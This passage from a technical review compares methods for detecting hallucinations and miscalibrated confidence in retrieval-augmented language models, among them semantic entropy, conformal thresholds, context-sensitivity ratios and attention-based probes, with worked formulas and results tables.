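The two studies differ in ways that could explain most of the disagreement. Olufadewa and colleagues retrieved ten passages, so the context was more likely to contain something that lowered the probability of a wrong answer. Their questions came from financial filings, where a model is less likely to have a confident answer from training. Most importantly, their test set includes misleading passages "designed to trigger high predictive entropy". If the researchers chose the difficult cases partly because they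 raise entropy, one would expect a strong link between entropy and errors. In 67 of the 100 high-entropy failures they examined, the top-ranked passage was on topic but factually contradictory. By contrast, a model that has one uninformative passage and a well-remembered answer has low entropy but no evidence to support the answer.

A correlation of 0.85 is also hard to reconcile with the other two percentages if each answer has a yes-or-no label. A score with two values, one with a hallucination rate of 6% and the other 72%, can have a correlation of at most about 0.7 with such labels. The 0.85 may instead describe averages over groups of answers or a graded measure of hallucination, so it can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.285.

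### Stated confidence and distracting passages

A model's stated confidence doesn't have to follow its token probabilities, since the model could in principle read the passages and lower its confidence when they are poor. In *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly failed to do this. With three passages from a real search component, each model's calibration error averaged more than 0.4 over four question sets. The error was much lower on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it ranged from 0.17 to 0.27.

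The researchers then controlled the passages for two of the models. They gave each model one passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two distracting passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written:

- Passages that supported a wrong answer raised the calibration error most, by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same although the sources now contradicted each other.
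- On-topic passages without the answer, and passages about something else entirely, both raised the average confidence. Neither gave the models any reason to be surer.
- Passages about something else also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell by 8.6% and 15.7%, more than with on-topic passages.

The correct passage was present throughout, so these results concern clutter and conflict more than missing evidence. On sets of three such generated passages, P(True)'s average AUROC ranged from 0.434 to 0.592 across the four models, compared with 0.605 to 0.730 for stated confidence with a plain prompt.

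Liu and colleagues trained the models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage, then the whole set, before answering and stating a confidence. The average calibration error fell from 0.411 to 0.266 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.437 to 0.344 for the weakest model. All four models remained above 0.25, a level they consider unsatisfactory. They also trained the models to answer from memory when no passage helps or when passages conflict, which can produce a well-calibrated answer with no supporting evidence.

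Hedging words show a similar weakness. *BLUFF-1000*, a benchmark from the research programme Algoverse, pairs each of 500 questions with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous one. A model should hedge more with the ambiguous set, and mainly when its answer is wrong. None of the seven models tested matched its hedging to the quality of the sources. The benchmark's abstract calls these findings "initial indications", and counting hedging words is a crude measure, since a model can describe a conflict between sources precisely without using any.

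Giving a model a search tool can also make it overconfident. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B with and without tools, using only questions it got wrong in every condition. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.859 without search, 0.911 with search and 0.967 after training to use search. A tool for running code had the reverse effect on mathematics problems. On MATH-500, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.971 without the tool to 0.913 with it, and to 0.890 after training to use it.

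The researchers attribute the difference to the tools, since a failed program gives a clear signal of error and a page of search results does not. But the subject also changed, from trivia to mathematics, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject.

Their remedy is a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence *q*. A simple version gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between *q* and the outcome. But a correct answer with zero confidence then earns $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so the model can settle for being wrong and modest. Xuan and colleagues replaced it with

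$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if correct} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong,}\end{cases}$$

which always pays at least 1 for a correct answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p* and the two weights are equal, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, so honesty pays. Rewards of this general kind cut the calibration error by up to 68%.

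The problem persists in newer products. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, with and without web search. The paper's current version reports tests from August 2026. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%, but calibration got worse for all four models as their stated confidence became inflated. The number of searches also helped predict errors. GPT-5-mini was right on 94.3% of the questions it answered without searching, 85.7% after one search and 65.2% after two, presumably because it searched again on harder questions.

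This pattern does not always hold. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, found that search helped on macroeconomics and sport but was often useless or harmful on politics and on science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions.

### More refusals, but still overconfident

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that a model given useless passages can also refuse too often, even though inflated confidence suggests that it should answer too often. They first identified which questions Qwen2.5-7B could usually answer without documents, then gave it ten documents that resembled the question but lacked the answer.

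| Qwen2.5-7B | No documents | Ten without the answer | Nine without, one with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, of all questions | 2.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Refused, of questions it could answer unaided | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Correct, of questions it answered | 41.1% | 16.8% | 86.3% |

About half of the refused questions were ones the model lacked the knowledge to answer, roughly their share of the whole test, so refusals were almost unrelated to whether the model had that knowledge. Whether that is a fault depends on the system's purpose. If it may give only supported answers, it should abstain on all of these questions, and by that standard Qwen refused far too few.

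This result is compatible with the one from *NOVA*. Liu and colleagues kept a correct passage in their controlled tests and measured confidence, while Zhou and colleagues removed it and counted refusals. Zhou and colleagues also found that the answers the model still gave were overconfident when confidence was measured by how much repeated answers agreed. The model's stated confidence, by contrast, had a better Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) with ten useless documents than with none, for all four prompts in both English and Chinese. But these scores exclude refusals, so they cover a different set of answers in each condition.

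Training could change the trade-off but didn't remove it. Teaching the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong raised the rate at which it wrongly refused to answer when given useless documents from 35.5% to 67.8%. Including useless documents in the training prompts lowered that rate to 27.0%. But when one document contained the answer, the model trained this way wrongly refused 17.1% of questions, while the model without this training refused none.

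Zhou and colleagues therefore tried using two uncertainty scores, one without documents ($U_{\text{LLM}}$) and one with them ($U_{\text{RALM}}$). The system looks at the first score and at the change,

$$\Delta U = U_{\text{RALM}} - U_{\text{LLM}},$$

to decide whether the model should answer from memory, use the documents or abstain. With ten useless documents and the untrained model, wrongful refusals were 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for a single threshold on uncertainty. The share of questions handled properly, by a correct answer or a justified refusal, rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. Much of the gain comes from letting the model answer from memory, so it is a gain in correctness and not in support.

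### Comparing probabilities with and without the context

Other methods make this comparison token by token. Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, define the context sensitivity ratio of a token $t_i$ as

$$\text{CSR}(t_i) = \frac{\log p(t_i \mid D, q, t_{<i})}{\log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}) + \varepsilon},$$

where *D* is the retrieved documents, *q* the question, $t_{<i}$ the answer so far and *ε* a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is below 1 if the documents make the token more likely and above 1 if they make it less likely. The method flags a token as hallucinated if its ratio reaches a threshold. Lee and Yu tried 0.1 to 0.4.

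The ratio does better than a simple difference on the invented stadium examples from earlier, again treating each answer as a single token:

| Answer | Passage | Probability without → with passage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | Names it as the ground | 0.001 → 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Old Trafford | Names it as the ground | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Wembley | Reports a cup final there | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.35 |
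| Old Trafford | History of the club's shirts | 0.95 → 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Recreation Ground | History of the club's shirts | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.00 |

On a logarithmic scale, the small rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is clearly different from no change. A threshold of 0.3 passes the two supported answers and flags the other three, but a threshold of 0.4 also passes the unsupported answer "Wembley".

A larger problem is that any token the documents don't affect has a ratio of about 1, and this includes ordinary words that are predictable from the sentence's grammar. At these thresholds, the method would flag many such tokens. That may be why changing the threshold made little difference in most languages, and why the flagged text matched human labels only loosely.

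Lee and Yu scored the match between the method and the labellers by dividing the number of characters both had marked by the number either had marked. Scores ranged from 0.215 in Spanish to 0.506 in Finnish, with an average of 0.363 over nine languages. An earlier method that retrieves evidence and rewrites the answer scored 0.279. The labellers marked factual errors in answers that models had written without the documents. If the search finds nothing useful, nearly every true statement looks hallucinated, which would be the correct result if the task were to check whether the documents support each statement.

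Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, uses almost the same comparison for another purpose. Let $S_{\text{prior}}$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the *correct* answer without context, and $S_{\text{post}}$ the same with context. Normalized Context Utilization is

$$\text{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{prior}} - S_{\text{post}}}{S_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon},$$

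with values below 0 counted as 0. For a one-token answer, it is simply 1 minus the context sensitivity ratio. It requires an answer key, so it can compare models but can't check answers in a live system.

When given the correct passage, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored between 0.864 and 0.868, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.777. The study then replaced the correct answer in the passage with an invented one and reports that GPT-4o-mini overrode the passage in 47.1% of cases, compared with 34.9% for the smallest Qwen model. But the test counts an override whenever the original answer keeps an average token probability above 0.05, so a model could give the invented answer a probability of 0.9 and still be counted as overriding the passage.

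The study also shows that such ratios can become extreme when the formula divides by a number close to zero. GPT-4o-mini was almost certain of some answers beforehand, so its average score was −7,779 without the lower limit of 0. A context sensitivity ratio can have the same problem, reaching about 100 when a token's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, a change that hardly matters in practice.

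### Conformal thresholds

The scores so far leave the operator to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction chooses one from past cases and comes with a guarantee. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, applied it to RAG systems by turning eight datasets into multiple-choice questions, so that the model gives a probability to each option. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

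1. Take a calibration set of *n* questions with known answers, and give each question the score $1 - p$, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct option.
2. Sort the scores and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where *α* is the acceptable error rate.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and *α* = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the threshold is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For four options with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, it keeps the first two. A larger set means more uncertainty.

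The set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

In *URAG*, with *α* = 0.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, sets from a basic RAG system contained the correct answer in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset, close to the 90% target. But the sets were sometimes too large to be useful. On HealthVer, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a medical claim, the average set contained 2.65 of the three options, about the same as without retrieval (2.62). On questions about changes to computer code, retrieval shrank the average set from 4.64 options to 2.46. Adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved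 ones lowered accuracy and enlarged the sets for most systems on two of three datasets. The third was a coding test where the model was already right 88% of the time without retrieval.

The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions, including in the quality of their passages. Suppose that 80% of the calibration questions had sufficient context, and that the sets contained the correct answer for 96% of those and 66% of the rest. The average is then exactly 90%. If the document collection goes out of date and only 30% of questions have sufficient context, the average falls to 75%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The average also hides weaker performance on thin evidence. Even while the guarantee held, 34% of the sets for questions with insufficient context were missing the correct answer.

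Nguyen and colleagues don't measure this loss, because they calibrate each dataset on its own questions, including the variants they built with unrelated documents. An operator could reduce the loss by calibrating separately for contexts that a rater labels sufficient and insufficient. In the example, both groups would then be at 90%, and a change in their proportions would not lower that figure as long as the contexts within each group stayed similar. The insufficient group would need larger sets, which would often contain most of the options.

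## Consistency checks across repeated answers

A system can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, whereas perplexity, P(True) and stated confidence each need only one answer. The answers can differ because models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely ones. A fact that a model learned well, or that the passage states plainly, should appear in nearly every answer, while an invented date or name tends to change from one answer to the next.

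Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tried this on short biographies that GPT-3 had written:

1. The model writes the main answer at temperature 0, so that it always picks the most likely token.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A checker compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. The sentence's risk score is the average result over the samples.

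The best checker was a language model asked whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples don't support scores 0.75. Human labellers had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as inaccurate, so a random detector would have an area under the precision-recall curve of 73%. The language model checker reached 93.4%, but it needs a lot of computation. A biography of eight sentences, about the average here, takes 20 extra answers and 160 checks. Fewer samples also work, with some loss of accuracy.

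The same checker did better when it compared the sentences with real Wikipedia text rather than with the samples. The samples are a substitute for a source, and a system that has retrieved passages already has a source.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much a model's repeated answers to a question vary in meaning, regardless of wording. For example, if the question is what year a village cricket club started, "1887" and "It was founded in 1887" count as the same answer, while "1887" and "1902" count as different answers.

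1. **Sample.** The model gives ten answers at temperature 1. It also gives one at temperature 0.1, which serves as its actual answer.
2. **Cluster.** Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "1952" and "The club started in 1952" belong together. The system compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
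3. **Compute the entropy.** If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group *c*, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c).$$

If seven of ten answers mean 1952, two mean 1953 and one means 1961, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten differ.

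Clustering the answers adds computation. Ten answers take nine comparisons in two directions, or 18 entailment checks, if they all agree, and 45 comparisons with up to 90 checks if they all differ. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the checks, but a small entailment model can also do them.

Mutual entailment can be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in two others. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

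The formula above counts answers, while the standard version weights each answer by its probability, which can change the score greatly. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, give an example in which five of ten answers are "Saudi Arabia" and the other five name five different countries. Counting gives 1.50 nats. Their weighted calculation gives 0.52 nats because it adds the high probability of "Saudi Arabia" five times. Adding each distinct answer only once would give 1.24 nats. A threshold from one implementation therefore doesn't work in another.

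Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of the original claim and three new answers to each question. This also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

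These figures measure how well the method finds gaps in a model's memory. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that come with some of the question sets because models made too few errors when given them.

### Results on newer models

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compared 17 methods on ten models and eight question sets. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight sets for two of the models:

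| Method | Repeated answers? | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Yes | 0.648 | 0.588 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | Yes | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | Yes | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | Yes | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | No | 0.665 | 0.678 |

Kernel language entropy measures degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups. It did best among these repeated-answer methods, but its averages are still far below 0.790. For GPT-4o-mini, perplexity beat the weighted version of semantic entropy on all eight sets and the counting version on seven, with a fraction of the computation. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, labelled the answers, and its mistakes may have lowered all the scores, but they wouldn't explain why repeated sampling did worse than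 a single answer.

Vipulanandan and colleagues refine semantic entropy by adjusting each answer's probability according to how unstable it is. They report consistent improvements in 116 tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the errors that sampling is worst at finding have scores near zero, which the adjustment hardly changes.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement across repeated answers shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be unsupported. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a well-known fact.

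*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. The study tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that vary across samples, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. The models answered without being given any passages.

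| AUROC, lowest to highest | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The result in the first row is almost true by definition, because a consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no correct answer can score lower. The other two rows are more informative because neither method relies on repeated answers agreeing, yet both also did worse on consistent errors.

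Tan and colleagues also counted the errors of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors is therefore consistent, and sampling can't detect consistent errors.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that about 12% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers on SQuAD were identical in all ten runs. Consistent errors like these lower a detector's overall AUROC. The averages behind the first row of the table are AUROCs of 0.46 for consistent errors and 0.88 for the rest, so the overall AUROC is about 0.83 if 12% of errors are consistent and 0.67 if half are.

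### When the model has passages

Repeated answers agree more when the model is given relevant passages. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, gave Llama-2-7B passages that made the answers to TriviaQA questions easy to find. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50.

In that test, the greater agreement was mostly justified. But Soudani and colleagues found that EigV, a similar measure, fell just as far when the document was irrelevant. A drop in entropy after retrieval therefore doesn't show that the passages helped. Zhou and colleagues also found that Qwen's repeated answers agreed too much when its documents were useless.

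How well sampling works should depend on why the evidence is thin. If two passages name different singers, the answers may alternate between them, and the entropy will rise. If the passages contain nothing useful, the entropy will rise only when no single guess is much more probable than the others. If a single passage names the wrong singer, as in Setiawan's Anne Archer example, a model that copies it will give the same name ten times. Drawing more samples doesn't help in that case, because they all rely on the same passage.

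### Varying the question and the passages

One fix is to reword the question. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's answers to several questions that mean the same thing. A model that always answers "1952" when asked what year the club started might answer "1948" when given today's date and asked how old the club is. Five rewordings with two answers each require ten extra answers, as many as semantic entropy, plus at least one call to write the rewordings. The method misses a false answer that the model repeats under every rewording. It also misses an error copied from a passage, because rewording the question doesn't change the passage.

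Changing the passages can reveal where an answer comes from. The simplest change is to remove one passage at a time and ask again, which takes five extra answers for five passages. In Setiawan's misleading test, removing the altered passage would leave only passages without an answer. The models nearly always abstained on those when told to, so "Anne Archer" should disappear, which would show that the answer depended on one passage. But a correct answer found in only one passage would disappear too.

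If an answer stays the same whichever single passage is removed, two passages may support it, or it may come from the model's memory. Removing all the passages at once, as Setiawan did to check answers against memory, helps distinguish these cases and takes one more model call.

A system can also swap a name in the passage and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the model is using the passage; otherwise, the answer probably comes from memory. This takes one edit and one extra answer, but Setiawan's test showed that good edits are hard to automate. These changes can show how much the answer depends on the original passage, but not whether the passage was right.

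### Comparing different models

Two models are less likely to make the same mistake than one model is to repeat it. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Earlier methods, including *SAC3*, sample answers from two models and measure how far they agree. Tan and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question. They propose a method that needs no extra answers and only one pass through the second model per question. The second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier, called a probe, uses that model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system combines this estimate with one from a similar probe on the first model, but both probes must first be trained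 on answers already labeled correct or incorrect.

On consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set. When training and test questions came from different sets, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

Some of this gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, its own probe scored 0.825 alone, 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama added, and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama added. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best result came from ignoring the 7-billion-parameter model's probe. An operator who can run such a large model on every question might do better to use it to generate the answers.

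The 9.6% figure comes from questions without passages, where the models' errors depend on their separate training. If both models read the same misleading passage, they can easily copy the same error, so their agreement would add little evidence that the answer is correct.

### Training a model to vary its wrong answers

Li and colleagues try to make a model vary the wrong answers it would otherwise repeat. One of their methods trains the model on up to nine wordings of each correct answer. The other trains it to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of nearly identical ones. The goal is for the model's repeated answers to differ only in wording when it has learned the answer, but to differ in meaning when it hasn't.

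One example asks what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The correct answer is white, but before training the model answered "Orange" all nine times. After training, its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. These were still wrong, but they varied enough for semantic entropy to flag them.

The method takes nine samples per question, which the model generates in one batch. The table averages the AUROC of semantic entropy over three models and three question sets, and accuracy over the three models:

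| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8% |
| One wording per answer | 0.736 | 55.2% |
| Several wordings per answer | 0.749 | 58.5% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 | 65.8% |
| Several wordings, then preference | 0.761 | 58.4% |

Ordinary training with one wording accounts for about half of the largest gain. Training on preferences alone seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it improves detection by 3.4 points without making the answers less accurate. None of the methods that train for variety changed accuracy much on the other two question sets.

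The size of the benefit is uncertain. For the untrained Qwen model on NQ-Open, the paper gives two different scores for semantic entropy, 0.715 and 0.629, a gap larger than nearly all the gains. A more direct measure is the share of wrong answers that go unflagged at a threshold that flags 20% of the correct ones. Training on several wordings cut that share from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open.

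Questions with several good answers remain a problem. When a model was asked where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body, its answers included neutrophils, phagocytes and "certain cells", so the entropy was high even though its main answer was correct. The training also does nothing to make a model depart from a passage. A model that copies "Anne Archer" might phrase the claim in nine ways and still name the same singer each time.

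### Substitutes that need one answer

Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling once the system is in use. To train one, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. A linear classifier then learned to predict the label from the model's hidden state during a single answer. Training doesn't require correct answers to the questions. The classifier works almost as well before the model has written its first token, so a system could decline a question without generating anything.

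The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They detected wrong answers almost as well as methods that sample ten more answers. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which describes a RAG detector built on such probes, puts the loss in precision at about 10%, citing earlier work. The probes were trained without passages, but when Kossen and colleagues supplied the TriviaQA passages, the predicted chance of high entropy fell along with the real entropy. Even a perfect probe would only reproduce semantic entropy, so it would also miss errors that the model makes consistently.

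The Calibrated Entropy Score of Villani and colleagues needs no hidden states. It uses the entropy of the model's choice at each token. From a collection of earlier answers, the system works out $F(h)$, the share of tokens with an entropy of *h* or less. For a new answer with average token entropy $\bar{h}$ and highest token entropy $h_{\max}$, the score is

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}.$$

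If 80% of the earlier tokens had entropy at or below the new answer's average, and 98% had entropy at or below its maximum, the score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.98}$, or 0.89. Because of the second factor, one high-entropy token can raise the score of a long answer whose other tokens have low entropy.

This score beat semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 tests and matched kernel language entropy, so replacing repeated sampling with it did not reduce accuracy in those tests. The comparison may favour the score slightly, because the researchers used the same 500 answers to build *F* and to test the score, and their formula was the best of 44 variants on the same tests.

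Its advantage over perplexity is much smaller, averaging about half a percentage point for each of the two models in the earlier table. Villani and colleagues warn that it works less well on answers shorter than ten tokens and that, like perplexity, it can't distinguish a confident error from a correct answer.

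## Signals read from inside the model

Confidence scores and consistency checks rely on a model's outputs. The computations that produce an answer may hold more information, including whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's parametric knowledge.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates in a series of layers. Llama-2-7B, which many of these studies use, has 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads first bring in information from the text so far. Every head gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the model is about to name a village club's ground, one head might put most of its weight on "Mill Lane" in the passage. A feed-forward network then changes each token's hidden state separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what a model learned in training.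 An answer copied from the passage should therefore depend more on attention, while an answer drawn from training should depend more on the feed-forward networks.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is unsupported. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1 and 0.5, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability would be $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. The weights come from training on labelled answers. A successful probe shows that the hidden states differ between supported and unsupported answers, but not why.

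### Attention to the context

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the attention on the context with the attention on what the model has already written. For each head, let $A_{\text{context}}$ be the average weight on a context token and $A_{\text{new}}$ the average weight on a generated token. The lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

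If an attention head puts a total weight of 0.6 on 400 context tokens and 0.4 on 20 generated tokens, the average weights per token are 0.0015 and 0.02. The ratio of the context average to the sum of the two averages is only 0.07, although most of the weight is on the context. A low ratio is not suspicious in itself, so a classifier has to learn which values are normal for each head. For Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the classifier receives one ratio per head, averaged over a stretch of text.

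The researchers trained it on Llama-2-7B's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o marking the invented parts. The table shows AUROC for detectors trained on the question-answering data:

| Same task → summaries | Boundaries of invented parts given | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.912 → 0.853 | 0.871 → 0.661 |
| Probe on hidden states, layer 28 | 0.914 → 0.836 | 0.973 → 0.577 |
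| Entailment model trained on other data | 0.766 on summaries | 0.571 on summaries |

In live use, the start and end of an invented part aren't known in advance, so the last column is more realistic. In that column, the hidden-state probe did better on the task it was trained on, but the lookback ratios transferred better to a new task.

### Separating copying from stored knowledge

A head can put its weight on the right words without that information reaching the answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, therefore compute two scores for each token of the answer:

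- **External context score.** For a given head, take the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights and average their final hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the current token.
- **Parametric knowledge score.** The "logit lens" converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. The score is the difference between these probabilities before and after a feed-forward network, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

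The method selects heads that tend to copy and late feed-forward networks whose scores correlate with hallucination. It then subtracts the weighted context scores from the weighted knowledge scores and averages the result over the answer.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Disrupting the copying heads or amplifying the selected feed-forward networks reduced the likelihood of truthful answers more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model. This is evidence that these parts matter for answering from a passage, though a score based on them could still be poor at detecting hallucinations.

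On RAGTruth, the better of ReDeEP's two versions scored an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA (a classifier trained on hidden states) scored 0.704, a semantic entropy probe 0.714 and perplexity 0.509. On Dolly, a smaller set with accurate contexts, ReDeEP scored 0.735 to 0.842.

Most of the RAGTruth result may come from recognising which task an answer belongs to. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out that RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and "data-to-text", where a model describes a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries. A rule that flags all data-to-text answers and no others has an AUROC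 of 0.712. Within each task, the token version of ReDeEP scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text, which is worse than guessing.

### Comparing retrieved passages with random ones

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid having to select heads and layers. They measure use of the context by running the finished answer through the model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones. Let *P* and *Q* be the two sets of next-token probabilities at some point in the answer, and $\hat{e}_v$ the embedding of token *v*, scaled to length 1. With the settings in the paper, the context score simplifies to

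$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\sum_v P(v)\,\hat{e}_v - \sum_v Q(v)\,\hat{e}_v\right\|^2.$$

It is 0 if the documents make no difference and grows as they shift probability to tokens with different meanings.

The score for internal knowledge measures how late the model settles on its next token. Let *p* be the final probability of the most likely token, $p_l$ its logit-lens probability at layer *l*, and $H_l$ the entropy of all the probabilities at that layer. For a model with *L* layers,

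$$I = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min(p_l/p,\,1)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}.$$

The numerator is large if the token becomes likely only in the last layers. The denominator lowers the score if the intermediate layers already had confident predictions. An answer's risk is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}I - \tfrac{1}{2}E$ over its tokens.

| AUROC, RAGTruth / HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
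|---|---|---|---|
| LUMINA | 0.765 / 0.915 | 0.857 / 0.917 | 0.769 / 0.990 |
| ReDeEP | 0.727 / 0.677 | 0.806 / 0.765 | 0.762 / 0.787 |
| SAPLMA, trained on labels | 0.651 / 0.881 | 0.834 / 0.893 | 0.807 / 0.967 |
| Entropy, adjusted for length | 0.696 / 0.910 | 0.768 / 0.783 | 0.761 / 0.919 |

HalluRAG consists of questions about Wikipedia articles. The published precision and recall figures imply that the high scores on it are based on just 79 or so answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were hallucinated. For Llama-2-7B, entropy alone did almost as well as LUMINA.

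The RAGTruth results again pool the three tasks. Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions to show that their scores measure what they should, and all four held. Two of the predictions were that summarization uses the context more than question answering does, and that data-to-text uses more internal knowledge than summarization does. But data-to-text also has a high hallucination rate, so a score that is higher for that task gets better pooled results. The finding therefore suggests that LUMINA could be using the shortcut Dubanowska and colleagues describe.

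### Using the context is not the same as being supported by it

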